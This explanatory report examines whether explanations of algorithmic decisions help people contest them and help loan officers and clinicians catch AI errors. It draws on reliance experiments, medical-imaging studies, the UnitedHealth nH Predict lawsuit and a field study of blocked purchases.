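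Demanding explanations may also have similar drawbacks whether people or machines make the decisions. Cordasco and Véliz argue in the *Journal of Business Ethics* (2026) that requiring reasons that others can check makes decisions less accurate when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go along. They would still require full explanations where these are needed for legality, fairness or trust.

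The comparison with human officials treats a stated reason mainly as a report of how someone reached a decision, but a reason can also bind the institution that gives it. Selbst and Barocas, citing the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, write that explanations distinguish a system that "vests authority in lawful process" from one that relies on an unaccountable person. Suppose a loan officer writes that the bank refused Leo because he owes too much. If Leo proves that he owes only £8,000, the bank has to lend to him or find another reason. If it has lent to someone with the same income and larger debts, he can ask why. He can make either challenge even if the officer really refused him because of his clothes, since the bank has still committed itself to the reason about debt.

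A SHAP share does not bind anyone in this way. It does not commit the lender to treating the next applicant with the same debts alike, and the lender could get a different share by changing what the applicant is compared with. It binds the lender only if the lender adopts it as its own reason and accepts that the refusal no longer stands if that reason turns out to be false. Zerilli and colleagues are right that a useful reason need not describe how the system works internally, but someone has to take responsibility for it.

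An institution that wants to refuse can keep giving new reasons, whether people or software write them. Pamuk still thinks people lose something when software replaces the official, because they can no longer argue their case to a person. A loan officer who tells Leo that he has too much debt can at least answer when he asks which debts.

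## Do explanations help professionals catch the AI's mistakes?

A loan officer who reads the system's advice before the refusal goes out could save Leo an appeal. The officer could ask him about the car loan, see that he has repaid it and correct the file. But in most experiments so far, explanations have made people more willing to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. Many researchers have hoped that explanations would show operators such as loan officers which advice to reject.

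Operators can accept AI advice that is wrong (over-reliance) or reject advice that is right (under-reliance). A single accuracy figure combines both errors, so it can rise even while operators catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

### How higher accuracy can hide missed errors

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each participant saw 16 real listings with advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice matched the judgment of car experts 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only the overall advice. Others also saw a written explanation, or the model's separate verdicts on the photographs and the technical details, or both. The table compares the plainest display with the fullest:

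| | Overall advice only | With explanations and separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode the advice when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The bottom row is a weighted average of the other two:

$$\text{accuracy}=a\,x+(1-a)\,y$$

Here a is the share of advice that is right, x is the share of right advice that people follow, and y is the share of wrong advice that they override. Because a was 0.75, the gain from people following right advice more often outweighed the loss from their overriding wrong advice less often. If the AI had been right only 40 per cent of the time and people had behaved the same way, the fuller display would have lowered accuracy from 53.4 to 52.2 per cent.

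The explanations did less harm than the separate verdicts. On average, explanations raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations therefore made the group more accurate overall but did not make it better at catching the AI's errors.

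When the two separate verdicts agreed, showing them made people follow right advice more often (80.0 per cent of the time, up from 70.8) but override wrong advice less often (25.0 per cent, down from 37.5). People evidently took the agreement as confirmation, but the researchers had made the advice right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so both could contain the same mistake.

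Mishra and colleagues excluded car dealers and appraisers, so none of their participants was a professional. This is typical of the field. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used novices. Professionals may be better at catching the AI's mistakes, since Mishra's participants who knew more about cars were more likely to override wrong advice.

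### Explanations and sources from a language model

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard factual questions with two possible answers. An invented assistant called Theta answered each question, and half its answers were wrong. Its explanations gave reasons for believing the answer and did not describe how a model had reached it. Depending on the question, participants saw the answer alone or with an explanation, links to sources, or both:

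| What Theta provided | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, but adding an explanation undid most of that reduction. The sources were real and mostly accurate, unlike some of the links that language models provide.

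Three of the 12 wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with these three answers 69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Because there were only three such questions, some of the difference may be due to the questions themselves.

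### Do explanations add anything to a confidence score?

In some earlier studies that seemed to show explanations made people more accurate, the AI was much better than the people, so anything that persuaded them to follow it would have raised their score. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, the AI alone 87.0 per cent, and people with the AI's help 74.6 per cent.

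In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore chose cases on which people and the AI did about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was a highlighted passage for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

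On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of that answer were right 88 per cent of the time. Adding explanations to the confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong.

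The exception was book reviews, where explaining the AI's answer improved people's performance by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on these reviews for themselves, and so learned to rely on it less. Participants found out after each review whether they had been right, and one reported ignoring the AI after its advice led to two wrong answers.

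*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers should pay more attention to this kind of learning. Loan officers have little chance to learn this way, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the arguments for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then followed the AI less on uncertain cases, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

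### What the pooled evidence shows

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It compared people working with an AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining them helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better.

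*AutoAnalysis* (2026) uses AI agents to find new experiments and add them to a similar analysis. Its latest estimate of the shortfall is 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). Newer systems have not closed the gap, but the two intervals overlap, so the new estimate doesn't show that combinations have become worse.

These averages measure the effect of combining people with AI, not the separate effect of explanations. Mishra and colleagues cite another meta-analysis that isolates the effect of explanations. It found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that showing explanations along with the AI's predictions did not improve it further.

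### Making people think before they see the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspected in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is. They tested cognitive forcing, which means designing the software to make people think before they accept advice.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In the simple designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

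When the AI was wrong, the results for picking the right ingredient were:

| | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Immediate suggestion and explanation | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by using the AI. Across all the meals, with right and wrong advice combined, the two AI groups did about equally well (56 and 57 per cent), so overall accuracy alone would give an employer no reason to prefer forcing. No group saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation, so the experiment cannot separate the harm caused by the explanation from the harm caused by the suggestion.

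Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who trusted or liked their system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A bank that chose software based on its loan officers' preferences might therefore pick a version that lets more errors through.

Forcing helped people pick the right ingredient whether or not they enjoyed mental effort. But on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only those who enjoyed mental effort improved significantly when the AI was wrong.

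### Making the advice easier to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the AI's advice without checking it. They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, in which a simulated AI helped people find the exit of a maze.

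Explanations did not reduce over-reliance on easy mazes. They did on harder ones, because checking the AI's explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to understand, and it also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers. Over-reliance therefore depends partly on working conditions, since a loan officer with two minutes per file has little reason to check the AI's decision, however good the explanation is.

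In a more realistic task, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026, *Show me the evidence*) showed 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims and asked them whether to use each verdict or do more research. Half the verdicts were wrong, and checking was easy because everyone could open the two documents behind each verdict with a click. People used 35.5 per cent of the wrong verdicts when they had no explanation, 39.5 per cent when the AI explained its verdict, and 32.1 per cent when it explained its uncertainty. These differences were not statistically significant.

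Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence kept the explanations from increasing over-reliance. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group without the evidence. Their results also suggest that explanations can lead people to skip the checks they are supposed to encourage. Among people without explanations, 83 per cent opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups with explanations.

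People check even less when the evidence is on another website. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who were given sources but opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may reflect other differences between the two groups.

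### Can the operator verify the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. If an AI marks a path out of a maze, anyone can check whether the path crosses a wall. But if an AI highlights the cheerful opening of a film review to explain why it rated the review positive, a person still has to read the rest of the review to find out whether the reviewer actually liked the film.

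Even in the maze, a marked path allows only a partial check, because a path that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit. Fok and Weld also expect that marking the path to one exit would not help much if the question were which of three exits is nearest, because the person would still have to find the paths to the other two.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In the other 24, they found no clear sign that explanations had produced such a gain. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the results were already known when they sorted the experiments. One of the five successes, a study of trivia questions, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues, whose team included both Fok and Weld, had earlier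 listed it among the studies where the AI would have done better alone.

The hypothesis fits most of the later evidence too. In the used-car experiment, the explanations described how the model had assessed the car but added no new evidence about it, and they did not help people catch errors. Kim and colleagues' sources gave people something to check the answer against, and did help. Even the contradictory explanations fit the hypothesis, because the population figures for Brazil and South America were enough to show that Theta's answer was wrong.

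However, people often fail to verify an answer when they can. Most participants accepted the answer about Brazil or others like it. In the meal experiment, participants could have compared the AI's list of recognised ingredients with the photograph and noticed what was missing, but only 8 per cent picked the right ingredient when they saw the wrong suggestion immediately. Making people wait or choose first helped, although the explanation was the same. The hypothesis does not explain why, but the effort and rewards that Vasconcelos and colleagues studied partly do.

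The result for book reviews is also hard to explain, because highlighted passages helped people on the cases that the AI got wrong, even though they do not verify a judgment about a whole review. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can expose an obvious flaw, such as an AI diagnosing lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. They expect this to be rare, because an AI can make a bad decision for a believable reason. It can also be right for a bad reason, in which case an operator who rejects its advice introduces an error.

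An explanation can therefore help an operator without being faithful to the model. Suppose the software shows Leo's loan officer an incorrect balance of £12,000 on Leo's car loan. The officer can ask for a statement and find the error, even if some other feature had a larger effect on the model's output. A SHAP share of −15 for debt could be perfectly faithful but give the officer no specific fact to check.

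This kind of checking works for records but not for predictions. A statement can prove that Leo has repaid his car loan, but nobody can verify today that he will repay the next one. Fok and Weld accept that this uncertainty limits what any explanation can do, and most decisions people want to contest involve some prediction.

### When is following the AI a mistake?

Uncertainty also makes over-reliance harder to define. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applicants with identical files. The AI predicts that neither will default, and the loan officer accepts both predictions. The first applicant repays and the second defaults. By the usual definition, the officer relied on the AI appropriately in the first case and over-relied on it in the second, although nobody could have told the cases apart.

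They call this outcome-graded reliance and prefer a strategy-graded version, which judges reliance by whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right, given what the person could know. They also warn that good reliance does not guarantee good decisions. Suppose that, working alone, Avery is right 80 per cent of the time and Blake 50 per cent. Both use an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time, but they can always tell when it is right. Neither ever over-relies, yet Avery is right in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 per cent of cases and Blake in only 55 per cent.

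Many researchers have measured trust instead, usually by asking people how much they trust the system. Raees and Papangelis argue that this does not show whether people rely on it appropriately. Someone may distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust it because it happens to agree with them. Counting how often people agree with the AI has a similar problem, because some would have given the same answer without it. Most of the 22 experiments in their review therefore used several steps, which lets researchers record a person's answer before and after the advice. Seven found that their interventions improved reliance, five found harm and six found no clear effect. The experiments are hard to compare because they defined appropriate reliance differently.

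Which definition is used matters less to Leo than whether the officer catches the error. Suppose the officer is right 60 per cent of the time and the system 99.999 per cent. Under the strategy-graded standard, an unsure officer should follow the system, and the bank will make fewer mistakes if its officers do. But if the system was wrong to refuse Leo, an officer who follows this policy will refuse him too, unless something in the file gives the officer a reason to check.

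## Have explanations helped doctors and patients correct medical AI?

Professionals should easily catch some AI mistakes, such as Fok and Weld's example of a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. But researchers have since reported that explanations with a very similar flaw hardly helped hospital clinicians. In medicine, explanations have mainly helped the people who build and test the models. Appeals often overturn an insurer's refusal to pay, but few patients appeal.

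### A model that looked at the bones

The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical software, has called on developers to make an AI model's logic clear enough for clinicians to review. In an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether such a review would catch a bad model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the experiment, which involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read up to nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

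Two cases came without AI advice, to show how well the clinicians did alone. Six came with a model's rating for each disease. Three of those ratings came from a reasonably accurate model, and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. Working alone, clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. With the AI, their accuracy was:

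| | Rating only | Rating and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points when they saw only its predictions, and by 9.1 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.9 to 13.2) when they also saw heat maps. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit from heat maps, but clinicians who saw them still did clearly worse than clinicians with no AI.

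One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted areas of low bone density, which is how old age shows up on an X-ray. Pneumonia is an infection of the lungs, so a clinician who saw that the model was relying on bone had good reason to ignore its rating. But the map showed only a coloured area. The clinician had to recognise that the area showed a feature common in elderly patients, and that this feature was irrelevant to pneumonia. Jabbour similarly said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means.

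### Where doctors look

Another group of researchers compared two kinds of explanation with 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictional AI assistant, which was right six times and wrong twice. Some physicians saw boxes drawn around the suspicious parts of the X-ray, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

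When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were right 92.8 per cent of the time, against 85.3 per cent for those who saw the typical case. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The boxes also led physicians to agree with the assistant faster, whether or not it was right, although physicians did not rate them as more useful. Radiologists had drawn the boxes by hand to imitate a very good system, so real software would probably do worse. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it shows only that the boxes made right advice more persuasive than the typical case did.

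Doctors may barely use the explanations when they decide to reject advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. The doctors wore glasses that recorded where they looked. They chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI's recommended doses, some of them dangerous, with four explanations. They could then change their doses.

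The doctors looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation. Each explanation got an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference too small to establish with only 19 doctors. The doctors later rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but the ones they rated highly were not the ones they had looked at most.

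*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) found that doctors in a similar simulation rejected unsafe AI advice more often than safe advice but paid no more attention to its explanations. This may be because a doctor who knows the normal dose can see that a recommendation is dangerous without asking how the AI arrived at it. Some doctors still followed unsafe advice, including a few who were persuaded by a colleague. Junior doctors were more likely than senior ones to refer the decision to someone else, a check that does not depend on an explanation.

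The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) found that 23 of 34 studies that measured effects on clinical decisions reported better diagnosis, but some of those results combine the effect of the explanation with the effect of the AI. In one study, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent when doctors used an AI with SmoothGrad maps, but the AI's answers alone might have produced the same improvement. The review also found that 24 of 33 studies reported increased trust, which is a benefit only if the AI is reliable.

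Explanations seem to help when they point to something a doctor can check in the scan. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists used AI to work out how far a cancer had spread. One kind of explanation let them find local errors by checking individual lesions against the scan, but it didn't let them check how the AI had combined the lesions into an overall stage. This fits Fok and Weld's hypothesis that explanations help only where they let people verify the answer.

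### Written reasons from a language model

A written explanation avoids some of the difficulty of reading a heat map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked alone. The others had help from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, which gave either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short reason for each.

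Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. They beat the group working alone by 12.2 percentage points and the group with a bare diagnosis by 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. Their figures for how often radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis as their own do not support this very well:

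| What GPT-4 provided | Diagnosis and reasons right | Diagnosis right, reasons wrong | Diagnosis and reasons wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

For the ranked list, the table counts only the top diagnosis. Radiologists followed that diagnosis far too often when it was wrong, perhaps because a list of five looks complete. They accepted wrong answers much less often with step-by-step reasoning than with the list, but about as often as with a bare diagnosis (30.4 per cent with reasoning, 30.6 per cent with the bare diagnosis). They accepted right answers at least as readily when the reasoning contained errors as when it did not, which suggests that many did not check it closely.

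Part of the gain came from GPT-4 being more accurate when it reasoned step by step. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. Radiologists followed right answers about nine times in ten, so one extra right answer in 20 could raise their accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. The reasoning still helped after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right. It had no significant effect when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, but this excluded the cases where the format mattered most.

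### Should doctors ask for reasons or for test results?

Two years before Jabbour's experiment appeared, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam warned against relying on explanations in this way, in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They argued that existing methods can give a rough idea of how a model works in general but are too unreliable to support a decision about one patient. Even a heat map that highlights the correct part of a lung does not show which feature there influenced the model. It could be the signs of infection, the outline of the heart or some quirk of the X-ray machine, and doctors tend to assume it was the feature they would have looked for.

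Ghassemi and colleagues prefer thorough validation to explanations. Validation means testing a model's predictions on patients whose true diagnosis is known, both where the model was developed and elsewhere. Doctors prescribe paracetamol without fully understanding how it works because trials have shown that it is safe and effective. On this view, regulators should hold AI to a similar standard and not require explanations before it is used.

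A single overall test result would not be enough, though. Suppose a model is right for 94 per cent of patients under 80 and only 50 per cent of older ones, who make up a tenth of the total. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.9\times 94\%+0.1\times 50\%=89.6\%$$

which hides the problem. Testing the over-80s separately would reveal it at once, and nobody would have to interpret a heat map. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) gives clinicians seven questions to ask before they trust an AI tool. These include whether its developers studied patients like theirs, what happens when it is wrong, and who is accountable when it fails. None of the seven asks for an explanation of an individual result.

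The best argument for explanations is that they can reveal when a model passes its tests for a bad reason. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from hundreds of details in patients' records. A closer look showed that the model treated a visit from a priest as a strong sign of imminent death. That pattern could hold up in tests at the same hospital but fail if visiting habits changed. Doctors might then react too slowly to a patient whom the model wrongly rated as safe. Researchers also used saliency maps to investigate models built to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and found that the models had learned shortcuts.

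These examples are consistent with the position of Ghassemi and colleagues, who recommend explanations for developers and auditors examining a model as a whole. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) recommends the same use, because a model may be biased if age or race has a disproportionate influence across many patients. It also warns that the main factors behind a model's correct predictions can overlap with those behind its mistakes. A doctor who sees the usual factors listed for a patient therefore can't tell from them whether the prediction is wrong.

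Validation has a similar limit. A doctor who knows that the model is right for 94 per cent of younger patients still doesn't know which six in every hundred it gets wrong. Explanations of individual cases are supposed to help the doctor spot those errors, but in experiments so far they rarely have. Until they do, the doctor's best protection is to know which kinds of patient the model fails on and to examine those patients independently.

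### What a patient would need to contest a diagnosis

Patients have even less chance of interpreting a heat map. In *The Four Dimensions of Contestable AI Diagnostics* (2020), Ploug and Holm conclude that to challenge a diagnosis, a patient would mostly need ordinary information about the system and its use. They group 13 requirements under four headings: the data the system uses, its possible biases, how well it performs, and how the work is divided between the system and health professionals.

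Suppose an AI reads the X-ray of Nora, who is 84, and suggests pneumonia. If she learns which records the system used, she may notice that they leave out her history of heart failure. If she learns that it performs badly on people over 80, she has a strong reason to ask for a second opinion. She can judge how much weight to give the diagnosis by comparing the system's error rate with that of doctors. She also needs to know whether a doctor read the X-ray independently or only approved the AI's answer, because a doctor who only approved it has not given her an independent opinion.

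Ploug and Holm point out that this requires less than many definitions of explainability. A hospital can supply the information without making its model simpler or less accurate, and doctors can answer comparable questions about their own diagnoses. The information won't prove that Nora has heart failure. But doctors can often settle a disputed diagnosis with another test, whereas Leo's lender can't test today whether he will repay. Nora therefore needs only enough evidence to get the test, provided the hospital will listen and somebody will pay.

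### Insurance denials and nH Predict

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, centres on the division of labour between software and doctors. It concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Potter (2026) recounts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died.

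The families who sued in November 2023 allege that UnitedHealth let a program called nH Predict make such decisions in place of doctors. The program compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how long the patient will need care.

UnitedHealth denies the allegation. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, use the estimate to plan a patient's discharge and to help decide when to review whether the patient still qualifies for coverage. Coordinators can approve further care but cannot refuse it. They send doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's rules to the individual patient and, UnitedHealth says, do not rely on nH Predict.

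The estimate could still affect refusals under this arrangement, because it influences when coordinators review a case and therefore when a physician can refuse. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also cites internal documents showing that the target for 2023 was to keep stays within 1 per cent of the program's projection, and that staff who missed it could be disciplined. A physician's signature also does not prove that the physician studied the case. In a separate lawsuit, patients allege that software at another insurer, Cigna, let the company's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second.

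#### What the patients were told

When UnitedHealth stops covering a nursing facility stay, the facility gives the patient a notice whose content federal regulators control. Patients get a second document, the Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage, only if they appeal, so they must decide whether to appeal before seeing the detailed reasons that might show whether an appeal is worthwhile.

The families also claim that their insurance contracts required UnitedHealth to list accurately every basis for a refusal. UnitedHealth Group replies that the families have not identified a specific clause, but acknowledges that its contracts promise "a written statement that explains why we said no". If nH Predict did influence a refusal, a statement that gave only the medical grounds could be true and still omit what the patient needed to challenge, as did the language models' explanations that left out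 religion.

#### What appeals changed

The families allege that about 90 per cent of appealed refusals were overturned, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 refusals would produce 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would re-examine the other 9,980. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversals don't establish the 90 per cent error rate that newspapers and campaigners have cited.

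Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole show a similar pattern. Insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against about 12 per cent of these refusals, and more than 80 per cent of the appeals succeeded. That is over 300,000 reversals, but it leaves about 2.8 million refusals that nobody challenged. If just one in eight of those was wrong, appeals missed more errors than they corrected. (These figures cover all kinds of care, and most of the refusals had nothing to do with nH Predict.)

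These appeals were about whether patients qualified for care, so patients could win without understanding the algorithm. They did need to know that they could appeal, and to have the time, help and money to do it while they were ill. A successful appeal corrects only one refusal and does not change the program's estimate for the next patient.

#### Where the case stands

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He let the families pursue their claims that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court will therefore examine who or what made the decisions, but not whether Lokken needed more than 19 days of care.

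The families have since obtained far more information than any patient's letter contained. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to do and whether they designed it to replace physicians' judgment. UnitedHealth must also disclose how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the program, and how it evaluated and disciplined the staff who recommended care. The court let UnitedHealth withhold the program's data, rules, source code and medical guidelines because it considered them irrelevant to the contract claims, although someone would need them to prove that the program's estimates were medically wrong.

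The US District Court for the District of Minnesota also cited a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth refused to cover care after a hospital stay more than twice as often once it began using the nH Predict program and naviHealth, the company that runs it. No patient could have discovered that from a notice about their own care. The increase is grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't show that nH Predict was the cause, because UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time, in 2019.

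No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise, or whether the families can represent everyone affected. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the families until 31 December 2026 to request permission to do so, and expects the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a new defence, that courts cannot second-guess insurance prices filed with a regulator. The families object in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that the request came too late. The defence matters because one way they calculate their losses is by how much they overpaid for insurance. By February 2026, three of the eight named plaintiffs were the estates of people who had died, so even if the families win, the court can give those three only money.

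## Do explanations make people accept decisions they could challenge?

Few Medicare Advantage patients appeal when an insurer refuses to pay, although most appeals succeed. A better explanation could lead more of them to appeal by showing them what to dispute. It could also persuade them that the refusal was reasonable when it was not. In experiments, explanations usually make people feel more fairly treated, and a vague one-sentence explanation slightly reduced complaints from real customers. But researchers have rarely checked whether the people who accepted a decision were right to do so.

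### Feeling fairly treated, appealing and winning

A person may feel fairly treated by a wrong decision, or may appeal one and still lose. Leo might think his lender's letter about his debts is fair and never discover that his file still lists a loan he has repaid. Or he might find the letter insulting, appeal at once, and lose because he sends payslips instead of the loan statement.

Researchers mostly study how people feel about AI decisions. Eight studies published between 2018 and 2025 all asked participants to rate fairness, trust, legitimacy or satisfaction. Only two also counted complaints, and none tracked whether a complaint succeeded. Success depends on much more than the explanation. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists access to evidence, a forum to hear the case, clear standards and effective remedies as equally necessary.

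The fact that someone did not appeal is also a poor sign that they were satisfied with the decision. Myers West's survey of social media users included 245 people who had chosen not to appeal against a platform's decision. According to *Designing for Contestation* (2021), some of them did not know how to appeal or did not expect a response.

### The blocked purchases

In *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm*, Tomaino, Abdulhalim and colleagues (2020) worked with an online shopping platform to study complaints from real customers. The platform's algorithm decides whether buyers have enough money in their accounts. The sample was 16,399 blocked purchases, worth about $164 each on average. The standard message gave only "customer-related issues" as the reason for the block. For every seventh purchase, the researchers added that the company blocks such purchases "to ensure the financial well-being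 of our customers". They describe the experiment in INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them*.

Everyone who received the standard message contacted customer support, while those who also received the extra sentence were 7.4 per cent less likely to. The sentence therefore prevented roughly 170 enquiries across about 2,340 purchases, one seventh of the sample. Staff also closed the remaining enquiries nearly two hours sooner on average. But a contact rate of 100 per cent is very unusual, so these customers may not be typical of people an algorithm turns down.

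The extra sentence gave customers no information about their own case, not even the account balance, which they could have checked. *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* acknowledges in its abstract that explanations of this kind leave out information that might help customers reverse a refusal.

Some customers may contact support only to find out what happened, not to contest the decision, and the sentence may have been enough for them. INSEAD Knowledge reports that customers who saw the sentence were no less likely to complete their purchases, which is some evidence that it did not make many of them give up on purchases the platform should have allowed. But if a tenth of the 170 customers had done so, the completion rate would have fallen by only about 0.7 percentage points, which the researchers could easily have missed.

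The team's laboratory experiments suggest that people care about the content of an explanation when they can act on it. Participants failed a test of visual perception. If they could retake it, those told where they had gone wrong were more satisfied and more likely to try again than those told only the purpose of the test or given no explanation. If they could not retake it, both kinds of explanation satisfied them equally. People who see no way to act on an explanation may therefore not notice that it lacks the information they would need to appeal.

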